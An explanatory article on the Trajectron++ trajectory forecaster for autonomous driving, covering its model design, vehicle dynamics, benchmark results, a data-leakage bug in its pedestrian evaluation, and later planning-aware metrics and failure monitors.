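# Trajectron++ and Marco Pavone's work on trajectory forecasting for safe autonomous driving

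## How Trajectron++ forecasts the paths of other road users

Trajectron++ is a machine-learning model that forecasts where cars, pedestrians and other road users will be over the next few seconds. Marco Pavone's robotics group at Stanford University developed it. *Trajectron++* (2020), the paper describing the model, has Tim Salzmann and Boris Ivanovic as equal first authors, Punarjay Chakravarty of the carmaker Ford as a co-author, and Pavone as senior author.

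In a modular design, a self-driving car's software is a chain called the driving stack. Perception software turns camera, radar and laser readings into a list of objects with their positions and speeds. A forecasting module estimates where each moving road user, or agent, will go. The planner then chooses a path for the self-driving car, or ego vehicle, and a controller converts that path into steering, throttle and braking. Cars that plan without good forecasts can get stuck at intersections or fail to merge into traffic, as the Stanford AI Lab noted in a plain-language account of the work.

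Many earlier forecasters output a single path for each agent. Suppose a car approaching a junction will go straight with probability 0.7 and turn with probability 0.3. In three seconds it will be either 30 m ahead, or 15 m ahead and 15 m to the side. A forecaster that minimises its average squared error will output the weighted mean of these positions, 25.5 m ahead and 4.5 m to the side, where the car will not be in either case. Outputting only the likelier path avoids this problem but omits a turn that has a 0.3 probability. Going straight and turning are distinct kinds of future behaviour, called modes, and a planner needs forecasts of both with their probabilities. It also needs the spread of possible positions within each mode, since a wide spread calls for a larger safety margin.

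### The 2019 Trajectron

Pavone's group had already built a forecaster of this kind for pedestrians. *The Trajectron* (Ivanovic and Pavone, 2018) represents a crowd as a graph, with a node for each person and an edge between people who are close together. The graph changes as people enter and leave the scene. An edge can gain weight over several time steps, so that a person detected intermittently at the limit of a sensor's range does not abruptly change everyone else's forecast.

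For each person, the Trajectron outputs a probability distribution over velocities and adds up the velocities to get positions. It caps speed at 12.42 m/s, which Ivanovic and Pavone took from the world record for running. They tested the model on two public collections of pedestrian recordings, with 1,536 people in all. The model used no map and did not represent obstacles, and its simple treatment of motion suited people, who can step in any direction, much better than cars. Trajectron++ keeps the overall structure and adds several classes of agent, maps, and equations for vehicle motion to handle road traffic.

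### How the model encodes a scene

Trajectron++ also starts from a graph, but its edges have a direction. An edge runs from agent A to agent B if A is close enough to influence B, and the distance that counts as close depends on B's class, because drivers look much farther ahead than pedestrians do. If the perception range were 30 m for cars and 10 m for pedestrians, a pedestrian 20 m from a car would affect the car's forecast, but the car would not affect the pedestrian's. The undirected edges of the 2019 model could not represent this asymmetry.

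The model then summarises each agent's recent movement with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a type of neural network that reads a sequence step by step and keeps a running summary. All agents of one class share the same network weights, so the model does not grow with the number of agents. To account for neighbours, the model adds together the states of all neighbours of the same class and passes the sum through another LSTM. This lets the same network handle any number of neighbours, but it loses some detail because the sum does not record which neighbour contributed which part. A learned weighting, called attention, then combines the results for the different classes.

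A convolutional neural network, the standard type for images, encodes a patch of map around the agent, rotated to match the agent's heading. The map marks features such as drivable road and crossings. The model combines all these summaries into one vector, x, which represents all its information about the agent's past and surroundings. The vector can also include other inputs, such as a candidate plan for the ego vehicle.

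When a new observation arrives, the LSTMs process only that observation, since they already hold a summary of the earlier ones. On a laptop with a 2.7 GHz processor, Salzmann and Ivanovic measured forecasting times of up to 1.2 seconds per scene, with most at or below one second. They considered this real-time performance because the model could run three to five times within the period it forecasts. This is still slow for a car, since an agent moving at 10 m/s covers ten metres in one second. A faster onboard computer would shorten the delay.

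### Twenty-five kinds of behaviour

To represent several possible futures, the model uses a latent variable, z. This is a quantity that appears nowhere in the data and that the model has to infer. In Trajectron++, z takes one of 25 values. Writing y for the future trajectory, the forecast is

p(y|x) = Σ_z p(y|x,z) p(z|x)

The probability of a future, given the scene, is a sum over all 25 kinds of behaviour. Each term is the probability of that kind of behaviour in the scene multiplied by the probability of the future if the agent behaves that way. In the junction example, one value of z might have probability 0.7 and lead to trajectories that go straight, while another has probability 0.3 and leads to turns. The two groups of trajectories stay separate, with no concentration of probability between them.

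The 25 values acquire their meaning during training rather than from labels assigned in advance. A value may therefore not match a manoeuvre that a person would recognise, and two values may represent the same manoeuvre.

For each value of z, a recurrent network called the decoder produces the forecast one time step at a time. At each step it outputs a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, over the agent's controls, which are the two components of velocity for a pedestrian, and acceleration and heading rate (how fast it turns) for a vehicle. With one Gaussian per value of z, the forecast at each step is a weighted mixture of 25 Gaussians. A planner can use this mixture directly, sample trajectories from it, or take only the most likely path.

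Training works on recorded traffic, where the actual future is available. The model learns by maximising

E_q[log p(y|x,z)] − β · KL(q(z|x,y) ‖ p(z|x)) + α · I(x;z)

Here q is a network used only in training. It takes the true future y as input and estimates which values of z fit it. The first term rewards the decoder for giving high probability to the recorded future, given the kind of behaviour indicated by q. On the road, q can't be used because the future is unknown, so the KL term penalises the gap between q's estimate and p(z|x), the estimate from the past alone. The final term rewards a strong statistical link between the scene and z, so that the model makes use of the latent variable.

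Salzmann and Ivanovic kept the weight β low early in training, so that z could absorb as much information about the future as possible, and then raised it along an S-shaped curve to shift the choice of z to the network that receives only the past. They kept α at 1. They also found that β needed to be larger when the input included a map, so the objective needs some tuning for each new set of inputs.

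### From controls to positions

The planner needs positions, so the model converts its controls into positions using a dynamics model, a fixed set of equations with no learned parameters. For a pedestrian, the dynamics model is a single integrator, in which the new position equals the old position plus the velocity times the length of the step. The variance of the position grows at each step by the variance of the velocity times the square of the step length.

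If a pedestrian's speed has a mean of 1.2 m/s and a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s, the forecast distance after one 0.4 s time step has a mean of 0.48 m and a standard deviation of 0.12 m. After twelve steps, or 4.8 s, the mean distance is 5.76 m. If the errors at different steps are independent, the standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of steps, to 0.12 × √12 ≈ 0.42 m.

Independence is a strong assumption, because someone who walks faster than expected in one time step will probably do so in the next. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the standard deviation would be 1.44 m. Training can partly compensate for this. The training objective is based on positions, so the decoder can learn to output a wider spread of velocities, and different values of z can represent brisk and slow walkers.

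Vehicles need a different model because they cannot step sideways. Trajectron++ treats a vehicle as a dynamically extended unicycle, whose state consists of a position (x, y), a heading φ and a speed v:

dx/dt = v cos φ, dy/dt = v sin φ, dφ/dt = ω, dv/dt = a

The controls are the heading rate ω and the acceleration a. The first two equations make the vehicle move in the direction it points, so it can shift sideways only by turning while it moves.

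A car that travels at a constant 10 m/s and turns at 0.2 rad/s follows a circle with a radius of 10/0.2 = 50 m. In half a second, its heading changes by 0.1 rad, just under six degrees, and it moves 50 × sin 0.1 ≈ 4.99 m forward and 50 × (1 − cos 0.1) ≈ 0.25 m to the side. When the heading rate is at most 0.001 rad/s, the path is nearly straight and the model switches to a simpler formula, because the exact one divides by the heading rate.

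Uncertainty is harder to carry through these equations because their sines and cosines turn a Gaussian into a curved, non-Gaussian distribution. Salzmann and Ivanovic replace the equations at each step with a straight-line approximation around the mean, as in the extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking moving objects. The result is again a Gaussian, now over position, heading and speed. All of these operations are differentiable, so it is possible to calculate how a small change in a control changes the position. Training can therefore use position errors to adjust the networks that output the controls, without recordings of the controls that other drivers actually used.

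### What "dynamically feasible" means

Trajectron++ is designed to produce "dynamically-feasible" forecasts, a term from the paper's subtitle. A trajectory is dynamically feasible under a given dynamics model if some sequence of controls would produce it from the agent's current state. Trajectron++ forecasts meet this definition because the model generates the controls first and then computes the trajectory from them.

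The property matters because networks that output vehicle states without constraints do make the errors it rules out. Adam Ścibior and colleagues, in *Imagining The Road Ahead* (2021), compared forecasters with and without a vehicle model, and the one without it sometimes produced cars that drove sideways or spun. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) applies the same idea to planning, generating the ego vehicle's path with unicycle equations instead of as a sequence of positions.

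The definition is weaker than the everyday sense of "physically possible", though, because it requires only that controls exist, not that a real car could carry them out. A Gaussian gives some probability to every value, however extreme. If the decoder outputs a mean acceleration of zero with a standard deviation of 2 m/s², about one sample in 16,000 will exceed 8 m/s² in either direction, which is roughly the limit for an ordinary car. With a standard deviation of 4 m/s², about one in 22 will. The equations don't limit the mean either.

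The same gap exists for turning, because heading rate and speed are independent in the unicycle model. A modelled car moving at 1 m/s can turn at 0.5 rad/s, which gives a radius of 2 m, while a real midsize saloon needs about 3 m. At zero speed, the modelled car can even rotate on the spot.

A trajectory computed from sampled controls obeys the vehicle equations exactly. The Gaussian over positions comes from the straight-line approximation, and a planner that picked one point from it at each time step could produce a path that no car could follow.

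Trajectron++ takes the map as one more part of its input vector. The Stanford AI Lab showed examples in which the map helped the forecasts follow the lane through a turn that the model otherwise undershot. But the map is not a hard constraint, because no equation in the model assigns zero probability to a path through a building.

Later work closed part of this gap. In *TPK*, Baden, Abouelazm and colleagues (2025) kept Trajectron++'s unicycle model for vehicles and cyclists but limited the network's outputs to at most 8 m/s² of acceleration or braking and a curvature of at most 0.3 per metre, which gives a minimum turning radius of about 3.3 m. For pedestrians, they replaced the single integrator because it lets velocity jump from one step to the next. The new model uses acceleration as its control input and limits it.

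None of their forecasts broke the limits, whereas 88% of those from HPTR, the published forecaster they built on, did. Their forecasts were slightly less accurate, with an average error for the best of six of 0.90 m, compared with 0.82 m for a version of HPTR that they retrained under similar conditions. Part of that difference may come from noise in the data, since 27% of the recorded trajectories in their dataset, Argoverse 2, also broke the limits. Some recorded vehicles appeared to accelerate at 202 m/s², which can only be tracking noise. A model with hard limits cannot reproduce such noise, so its measured error on the benchmark is higher.

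### Was Trajectron++ the first?

The Trajectron++ paper goes too far in describing its approach as "uniquely able" to guarantee dynamically feasible samples. Five months before the paper's first version appeared in January 2020, Cui, Nguyen and colleagues at Uber's self-driving division had published a forecaster with its own feasibility guarantee, in *Deep Kinematic Models for Kinematically Feasible Vehicle Trajectory Predictions* (2019). They had a network output acceleration and steering angle, then used the equations of a two-axle vehicle to turn these into positions. They also clipped acceleration to 8 m/s² and steering angle to 45 degrees.

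They tested the method on 240 hours of driving in several US cities and counted a forecast as infeasible if it contained a turn tighter than the vehicle could make. Their model produced 0% infeasible forecasts, compared with 26% for the same network without the vehicle equations. Position error after six seconds barely changed, at 4.21 m against 4.25 m, but heading error fell from 7.7 to 4.9 degrees. Uber then ran the model on board its self-driving vehicles.

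Uber's model gives a stronger guarantee of feasibility than Trajectron++. Its steering angle ties the rate of turning to the speed, so a stationary car cannot rotate, and its clipping rules out extreme commands. Trajectron++ would not be guaranteed to pass Uber's turning-radius test. In *Comfort by Construction*, Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues (2026) group the two methods together and object that such a layer carries out extreme commands it should forbid. The objection fits Trajectron++ well and Uber's model less well, although Uber's limit of 8 m/s² is still far harsher than anything a passenger would accept.

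Trajectron++ added uncertainty to forecasts based on vehicle equations. Uber's model output three trajectories for each vehicle, each with a probability but no spread around it. R2P2, a forecaster from 2018, produced a full distribution over vehicle paths but, as Cui and colleagues noted, did not include vehicle constraints. Trajectron++ combined the two ideas by passing a full distribution over controls through the vehicle equations, and it did so for pedestrians and vehicles in one model.

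The Trajectron++ supplement contains an analytic computation of how uncertainty builds up over a forecast, although Zheng, Son and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Deep Stochastic Kinematic Models for Probabilistic Motion Forecasting in Traffic* that no previous work had done this. For velocity controls, their variance formula is the one in the pedestrian example above, applied to each coordinate separately.

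Their experiments help show when the technique is useful. They added it to a more recent forecaster and scored the forecasts for vehicles by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1. When they trained on 1% of a large dataset from the robotaxi company Waymo, the best of their four versions raised the score from 0.170 to 0.193. With all the data, the best score was 0.391, compared with 0.387 without vehicle equations. Given enough recorded driving, a network apparently learns most of how cars move without the equations, which then help mainly by ruling out certain errors.

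## What the benchmark results showed and how they have held up

Researchers usually test a forecaster on recordings of real traffic. The model receives a few seconds of movement and forecasts the next few, and a script compares the forecast with what the people and cars did. These tests are open-loop, meaning that no car acts on the forecasts. In 2020, Trajectron++ had much lower errors than competing models in these tests. However, its pedestrian results were better than they should have been because a coding error let information about the future into the model's input.

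### How to score a forecast

Average displacement error (ADE) is the distance between the forecast and actual positions, averaged over all time steps. Final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step. If a forecast is off by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 m at three successive steps, its ADE is 0.3 m and its FDE is 0.6 m. Both scores suit a model that outputs one path, but they don't account for a second path with its own probability.

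Best-of-N error allows for several possible futures. The model draws N sample trajectories, usually 20, and only the one closest to the actual path counts. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) object in *MGF*, a paper on a newer pedestrian forecaster, that this ignores the other samples. A model could predict 19 paths that go through a wall and still get an excellent score if the twentieth matched the pedestrian's actual path.

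Best-of-N error is also a poor test of a model's probabilities. Suppose a car will turn with probability 0.3, but a model puts the probability at 0.1. At least one of its 20 samples will still be a turn 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰), compared with 99.9% for a model with the correct probability. The two models will get similar scores, although the difference in probability could matter a great deal for planning.

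Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is sensitive to both problems. It is −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability density that the model gave to what actually happened. For a one-dimensional Gaussian forecast with standard deviation σ and an error of e, it equals

e²/(2σ²) + log σ + ½ log 2π

The NLL for an error of 0.5 m is 0.73 if σ is 0.5 m. It rises to 11.1 if σ is 0.1 m, because the forecast was too confident, and to 1.64 if σ is 2 m, because the forecast was too vague. Densities can exceed one, so a good NLL is often negative.

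Ivanovic and Pavone wanted forecasters to output full distributions, and they were among the first to propose the version of negative log-likelihood (NLL) that became the main probabilistic score for Trajectron++. Some rival models output only samples, not a density formula, so Salzmann and Ivanovic drew 2,000 samples per model at each time step and fitted a smooth density to them, a method known as kernel density estimation.

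### The 2020 results for pedestrians

The standard pedestrian benchmark, ETH/UCY, combines five recordings from four places and includes 1,536 pedestrians, the same ones used for the first Trajectron. A model receives eight positions at intervals of 0.4 s (3.2 s in total) and forecasts the next twelve (4.8 s). Salzmann and Ivanovic trained Trajectron++ on four recordings and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each recording had served as the test. They left out the map to match earlier work.

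With the best of 20 samples, Trajectron++ had an average ADE of 0.19 m and an FDE of 0.41 m. MATF, the rival with the lowest FDE, scored 0.48 m and 0.90 m, and the first Trajectron scored 0.47 m and 0.92 m. The paper's headline claim of errors 55 to 60% lower comes from comparing Trajectron++ with MATF.

When Trajectron++ output only its most likely path, its ADE was 0.37 m and its FDE was 0.91 m. A simple LSTM that used only the pedestrian's own past scored 0.70 m and 1.52 m. An older model, Social Attention, had a lower published ADE of 0.30 m but an FDE of 2.59 m, and Salzmann and Ivanovic doubted those figures. On one recording, Social Attention's ADE was 0.33 m and its FDE was 3.92 m. An error of 3.92 m at the last of twelve steps alone would produce an ADE of 0.33 m, so the other eleven positions would have had to be almost perfect.

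Trajectron++ had an average NLL of −1.14, compared with 1.79 for the first Trajectron and 5.80 for Social-GAN, a widely used model that outputs samples. This means that Trajectron++ assigned about 19 times as much probability density to the actual trajectories as the first Trajectron did, as a geometric mean. A version of Trajectron++ that trained on velocities and added them up afterwards had nearly the same distance errors but an NLL of −0.74, so training directly on positions, through the dynamics model, mainly improved the estimate of uncertainty.

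In a separate test on the ETH university scene, adding a simple obstacle map reduced the share of sampled trajectories that hit an obstacle from 4.6% to 1.0%. For pedestrians close to an obstacle, the share fell from 21.5% to 4.9%.

### The 2020 results for road traffic

Salzmann and Ivanovic tested vehicle forecasts on nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 20-second driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, with object positions marked twice a second. For each vehicle, they tested the single most likely path on the public validation set. The table shows the average FDE in metres at four forecast lengths.

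| Forecaster | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.32 | 0.89 | 1.70 | 2.73 |
| Social LSTM | 0.47 | – | 1.61 | – |
| Convolutional Social Pooling | 0.46 | – | 1.50 | – |
| CAR-Net | 0.38 | – | 1.35 | – |
| SpAGNN | 0.36 | – | 1.23 | – |
| Trajectron++, basic version | 0.18 | 0.57 | 1.25 | 2.24 |
| Trajectron++ with vehicle dynamics | 0.07 | 0.45 | 1.13 | 2.17 |
| Trajectron++ with dynamics and map | 0.07 | 0.45 | 1.14 | 2.20 |

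The constant-velocity baseline assumes each car keeps its current heading and speed. Trajectron++ with dynamics and a map had 78% less error than this baseline at one second, 33% less at three seconds and 19% less at four. Training covered forecasts of only three seconds, so the four-second figure also reflects some extrapolation.

The lead over SpAGNN, the best published rival, is less certain. SpAGNN and the other three learned rivals had to detect and track cars from sensor data, whereas Trajectron++ received positions marked by human annotators. To compensate, Salzmann and Ivanovic subtracted the rivals' detection and tracking error, 22 to 24 cm, from their scores. But noisy tracks also distort the estimate of a car's speed, and the resulting forecast error grows with time. A speed error of 0.1 m/s moves a three-second forecast by 30 cm. Trajectron++ led by only 9 cm at three seconds,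 so SpAGNN might have matched or beaten it if given the same tracks.

Vehicle dynamics accounted for nearly all of the improvement over the basic version. They reduced the error at one second by more than half, and the NLL at four seconds from 0.87 to −0.76. The map did not reduce the distance error. It lowered the share of forecasts that crossed a road boundary at four seconds from 8.1% to 7.6%, but the basic version's share was lower still, at 6.9%. Salzmann and Ivanovic attributed the rise over the basic version to the greater variety of forecasts that came from training on positions.

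A further test added the ego vehicle's future path to the input to produce ego-conditioned forecasts. With the ego vehicle excluded from scoring, the average error for the other vehicles at four seconds fell from 2.09 m to 1.50 m, and boundary crossings fell from 7.6% to 4.2%. The gain may be smaller in actual use, because the recorded path already reflects the driver's reactions to the other cars. If the driver braked because a car cut in, the braking is a clue that the car would cut in, but the candidate paths a planner compares contain no such clues.

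### The coding error

InhwanBae (2022) explained the fault in the Trajectron++ code in a GitHub thread, *Issues in dataset preprocessing and ADE/FDE results*, while trying to reproduce the results of a later model. The code calculated velocities and accelerations with np.gradient, which estimates the rate of change at each point from the points on either side. For the last observed position, one of those points is in the future.

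Suppose a pedestrian's positions, recorded every 0.4 s, are 0.4 m, 0.8 m and 1.6 m, and the forecast starts after the second position. The past positions alone give a velocity of (0.8 − 0.4)/0.4 = 1.0 m/s. The faulty code used the positions before and after the second one and got (1.6 − 0.4)/0.8 = 1.5 m/s. A network given this velocity and the past positions can recover the next position exactly, since 0.4 + 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.6 m.

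Computing acceleration made the leak worse. The code applied the same function to the velocities, so the last observed acceleration depended on the next velocity, which depended on the position after that. As InhwanBae noted, this put two future positions into the input. On ETH/UCY, these positions cover the first 0.8 s of the forecast and can also reveal whether a pedestrian is about to speed up or turn.

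The fault was in the code branch for the 2020 conference paper, and the developers had already fixed their main code when InhwanBae posted. Chen and colleagues list corrected scores, which they attribute to a GitHub report of the problem, and do not describe rerunning the code themselves. The table compares these with the basic version's original scores. All scores are ADE/FDE in metres for the best of 20 samples.

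| Recording | 2020 paper | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| ETH | 0.39 / 0.83 | 0.61 / 1.03 |
| Hotel | 0.12 / 0.21 | 0.20 / 0.28 |
| Univ | 0.20 / 0.44 | 0.30 / 0.55 |
| Zara 1 | 0.15 / 0.33 | 0.24 / 0.41 |
| Zara 2 | 0.11 / 0.25 | 0.18 / 0.32 |
| Average | 0.19 / 0.41 | 0.31 / 0.52 |

Average ADE rose by 63% and FDE by 27%. The larger rise in ADE makes sense because ADE includes the early steps that the leak had revealed. The corrected scores are still about 35 to 40% lower than MATF's, so Trajectron++ improved on the methods it was compared with in its own paper. But PECNet, a forecaster from the same 2020 conference, scored 0.29 m ADE and 0.48 m FDE in Chen and colleagues' table, so without the error Trajectron++ would probably not have had the best pedestrian scores even at that conference.

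The correction covers only the best-of-20 scores. The NLL and the single-path errors for pedestrians probably came from the same faulty data. If so, they are also too favourable. The fault could affect NLL especially, since a model that can infer the next two positions can safely put nearly all its probability on them.

It is less clear whether the error affected nuScenes. InhwanBae's post concerns the pedestrian benchmark, but the published nuScenes numbers give some reason to suspect the same problem. The data has two positions a second, so a leak of two positions would cover exactly the first second of the forecast. The average error for pedestrians in nuScenes was 0.01 m at one second, then 0.17, 0.37 and 0.62 m at two, three and four seconds. One centimetre is a very small error for predicting where people will walk, and the errors grow steadily only after that first second. Pedestrians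 who stood still would lower the average, but at every forecast length. A rerun with corrected inputs would show whether nuScenes was affected.

### Which later papers inherited it

Other researchers built on the Trajectron++ code and its prepared data. One of the resulting models was DisDis, which InhwanBae was trying to reproduce. It came from *Personalized Trajectory Prediction via Distribution Discrimination* (2021). DisDis uses a version of Trajectron++ with no map or dynamics model and with 80 latent values instead of 25, and it trains the latent variable to separate kinds of behaviour more clearly. Its developers confirmed that they had used the faulty branch, and they updated their published results.

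InhwanBae retrained DisDis with the fix and found that it still beat a retrained Trajectron++. Their original ranking held because both models had the same advantage, but comparisons with models that used clean data, such as Social-GAN, had been unfair.

MID, a 2022 forecaster that generates paths by gradually removing noise from random ones, also needed a correction. In Chen and colleagues' table, it scores 0.31 m and 0.53 m, nearly the same as the corrected Trajectron++.

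### Later scores and the benchmark's own defects

Newer models have overtaken Trajectron++ on ETH/UCY. AgentFormer (2021) had an average displacement error (ADE) of 0.23 m and a final displacement error of 0.39 m. The same errors were 0.21 m and 0.35 m for EqMotion (2023), and 0.21 m and 0.34 m for MGF (2024). AgentFormer's errors are about a quarter below the corrected Trajectron++ scores, and those of EqMotion and MGF are about a third below. The best ADE in the 2024 comparison was still slightly higher than the 0.19 m that the faulty Trajectron++ code produced in 2020.

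Part of the recent progress comes from choosing the 20 samples better. MGF first generates about 500 trajectories, groups similar ones and outputs 20 representatives. When Chen and colleagues added this step to a simple version of their model, its errors fell from 0.33 m and 0.61 m to 0.29 m and 0.54 m. MGF's samples are also more spread out. Their endpoints are 2.48 m apart on average, compared with 1.37 m for Trajectron++. A wider spread makes it more likely that one of the 20 samples will land near the actual path, but spread alone doesn't make a forecast better, since samples scattered at random would be even further apart.

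Another problem is that the original ETH video runs too fast, as *Transformer Networks for Trajectory Forecasting* (2020) and *How many Observations are Enough?* (2022) mention. One remedy is to treat 0.4 s as six video frames instead of ten. If six is right, ten frames span 0.67 s of real time, and someone walking at 1.3 m/s appears to move at about 2.2 m/s. A model trained on the other four recordings then has to forecast walkers who appear unusually fast. This may help explain why ETH alone contributes 40% of the corrected Trajectron++ model's average ADE.

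Some researchers use the six-frame version and others the ten-frame version, which changes both the speeds and the amount of data. Chen and colleagues count 8,908 frames in the first and 5,492 in the second. There is also no official split between training and test data. SoPhie, one of the methods compared in the Trajectron++ paper, was trained on fewer scenes than usual, and some later researchers tuned their models on part of the test data. Amirian et al. (2020) had already warned that comparisons on such datasets can be controversial.

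In the Hotel recording, people walk in a different direction than in most of the other recordings, so a network can learn a directional bias from its training data that is wrong for Hotel. In the 2020 results, linear regression had an ADE of 0.39 m there, compared with 0.86 m for the simple LSTM, although the LSTM was better on the other four recordings. Trajectron++ avoids much of this problem by training on copies of each scene rotated in steps of 15 degrees.

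Trajectron++ does much worse on the Stanford Drone Dataset, which shows pedestrians, cyclists and cars from above in 20 scenes. Chen and colleagues list an average displacement error (ADE) of 19.3 pixels for Trajectron++ and 10.0 for PECNet, although the two models perform almost equally well on ETH/UCY. The size of that gap is uncertain because researchers have prepared and split the drone data in several incompatible ways.

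## Judging a forecast by its effect on the car's plan

Displacement errors and NLL don't account for where the ego vehicle is going, so a one-metre error counts the same whether another car is turning away or cutting in. In *Rethinking Trajectory Forecasting Evaluation* (July 2021), Ivanovic and Pavone argue that researchers should judge forecasters by their effect on the ego vehicle's plan. Their follow-up, *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation* (October 2021), extends the argument to object detection and adds a test on real traffic.

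### The argument

Ivanovic and Pavone point out that forecasting errors of equal size can have unequal consequences. Suppose a human driver next to the ego vehicle is about to turn right, and two forecasts of the driver's path have the same displacement error. One places the path a metre too close to the ego vehicle and triggers an evasive manoeuvre, while the other places it a metre too far away and leaves the plan unchanged. Because autonomous vehicles use forecasts for planning, Ivanovic and Pavone conclude that accuracy alone is a poor guide to which forecaster will work best in a car.

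The example is hard to dispute, but the argument matters in practice only if some forecasters make a larger share of their errors in harmful cases than others do. If all forecasters split their errors between harmless and harmful cases in the same way, average accuracy would still rank them correctly. Only experiments can show whether forecasters differ in this way.

Ivanovic and Pavone set four conditions for a better metric. It should penalise harmful errors more than harmless ones, require little enough computation to use on large datasets, and be interpretable. It should also not depend on any one planner, because companies use different planners and a metric built on one of them could favour forecasters whose output happens to suit it.

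### Why they did not simply compare plans

A metric based on plans already existed for object detectors, the perception software that finds cars and people in sensor data. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, trained a neural network to plan as human drivers do. It receives map features and the positions of surrounding objects over the past two seconds, and it outputs probabilities for where the car will be over the next four. To score a detector, they run this planner once with the true objects and once with the detected ones. Planning KL Divergence (PKL) measures the difference between the two outputs, summed over future time steps:

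PKL = Σ_t KL(p(x_t | true objects) ‖ p(x_t | detected objects))

Suppose the planner, given the true objects, drives on with probability 0.9 and brakes with probability 0.1. If the detector falsely reports a car just ahead, these probabilities might change to 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.8) ≈ 1.15. A false detection far behind might change them only to 0.88 and 0.12, for a divergence of about 0.002. When PKL and standard detection scores disagreed, human judges agreed with PKL 79% of the time.

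The same idea would work for forecasts if the plan based on the forecast were compared with the plan based on the true future. Ivanovic and Pavone rejected it because a fault in the planner could cause a bad score, and because real vehicles used neural planners much less often than other kinds. *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) describes one such fault. The PKL planner is not given the car's route, so at an intersection it may lack the information to choose the right turn. *Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving* (2022) adds that KL distances assume some randomness in the controller or the data, which is not always present.

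### Weighting errors by planning sensitivity

Instead of a planner, Ivanovic and Pavone use a planning cost, a formula that assigns a number to any possible movement of the car. Different planners can minimise the same cost and arrive at different paths. The cost is a weighted sum,

c = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + …

where each φ measures something relevant to driving, such as distance from the lane centre or closeness to another agent. They estimate the weights θ from recorded driving with continuous inverse optimal control, a method that finds weights under which the recorded path is better than small variations on it.

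They then calculate the gradient of the cost with respect to each agent's forecast position. Its magnitude, g, is the planning sensitivity, which measures how much the cost would change if the forecast position moved slightly. A planning-informed metric multiplies each agent's ordinary error by a weight that depends on g, then averages over the agents.

Their main example is a simulated head-on encounter. One forecast has the oncoming agent veer into the ego vehicle's path, and the other has it steer away. Both have an ADE of 0.075 and an FDE of 0.15. The sensitivity is 0.90 for the forecast that veers in, 0.21 for the one that steers away and 0.57 for the true future. The weight is

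1 + max(0, g − g_true)

which gives 1 + 0.33 = 1.33 for veering in and 1.00 for steering away. The weighted ADEs are 0.100 and 0.075, so the forecast that veers in scores 33% worse. Both papers give the difference as 25%, which is how much lower the smaller score is than the larger one.

This weight penalises false alarms. The agent did not veer into the car's path, so a planner that trusted the forecast would have braked or swerved more than necessary. The forecast that the agent would steer away is falsely reassuring, because the agent was on a near-collision course and the planner might have reacted too little. That error is arguably more dangerous, yet the formula adds no penalty for it. This fits poorly with Ivanovic and Pavone's stated aim of giving most weight to catastrophic errors.

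Replacing max(0, g − g_true) with the absolute difference would partly repair this. The weights would become 1.33 and 1.36, so both errors would count for more than a harmless one, but almost equally. Multiplying the part of the difference that comes from false reassurance by three would make that error count for more, raising its weight to 2.08. The factor of three would have to come from a judgement about how much worse a collision is than needless braking, which the gradient doesn't measure. The papers also suggest weights based on an agent's share of the total sensitivity. These use the sensitivity at the forecast position, so a forecast that wrongly moves an agent out of the way can reduce the weight of its own error.

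The gradient has another weakness in this example. The collision terms in the cost are bell-shaped functions of the distance r between the two agents, so their slope is zero at the peak. For a curve of width σ, the sensitivity is proportional to (r/σ²) exp(−r²/2σ²). With σ = 2 m, this equals 0.30 at a distance of 2 m but only 0.05 at 0.2 m. A forecast that puts another car almost exactly where the ego vehicle will be can therefore get a low sensitivity, even though the cost is near its maximum. Using the change in cost instead of its slope would avoid this.

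### The test on recorded traffic

For nuScenes, Ivanovic and Pavone used a six-term cost and learned the weights from 128 training scenes. The terms cover lane position, heading, distance to the goal, control effort, current distance to the nearest agent, and expected closest distance over the next three seconds. To check the result, they minimised the cost in each validation scene and compared the resulting path with the human driver's. The largest error in a scene averaged 0.59 m along one axis and 0.66 m along the other.

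These errors are small, but the forecasts did little to reduce them. Removing the forecast term increased them by only about 4 cm, to 0.63 m and 0.70 m. The learned weight on the present distance to other agents was 11.9, compared with 0.24 for the forecast distance. The learned cost therefore depends mostly on where other agents are now, which makes it a weak basis for judging forecasts.

Ivanovic and Pavone then grouped Trajectron++'s errors by planning sensitivity. The model's most likely paths were most accurate for the vehicles with the highest sensitivity, which the researchers found encouraging. This may be partly because these vehicles were easier to forecast, since cars that matter to the plan are often close by in slow traffic and do not go far in three seconds. For pedestrians, the model's full distributions were equally accurate at low and high sensitivity and less accurate in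 between.

This test was open-loop, but according to the October paper's abstract, the new metrics give a better estimate of closed-loop performance. In a closed-loop test, a planner acts on the forecasts, the car moves, and the next forecast starts from the new situation. Neither paper compares the metric with closed-loop driving results.

### Detecting harmful forecast failures on the road

*Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, including Ivanovic and Pavone, 2022) next introduced a monitor that detects falsely reassuring forecasts while the car drives. At each planning cycle, the monitor computes the planning cost under each of a set of sampled forecasts. Over the next few seconds, it compares these costs with the one that actually occurs and raises an alarm if the actual cost is higher than nearly all of them. For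 example, if a car expected to stay in its lane turns towards the ego vehicle, the cost rises and the monitor raises an alarm. There is no alarm if the car turns away, even though the forecast was just as wrong.

The method guarantees a limit on the rate of false alarms. Suppose the monitor uses 59 samples and raises an alarm only when the actual cost is at least as high as all of them. If the actual cost is not in the top 5% of the forecast distribution, a false alarm requires all 59 samples to fall below that top 5%, which has a probability of 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. The method cannot also guarantee a low rate of missed failures, because the bounds on the two error rates always add up to one.

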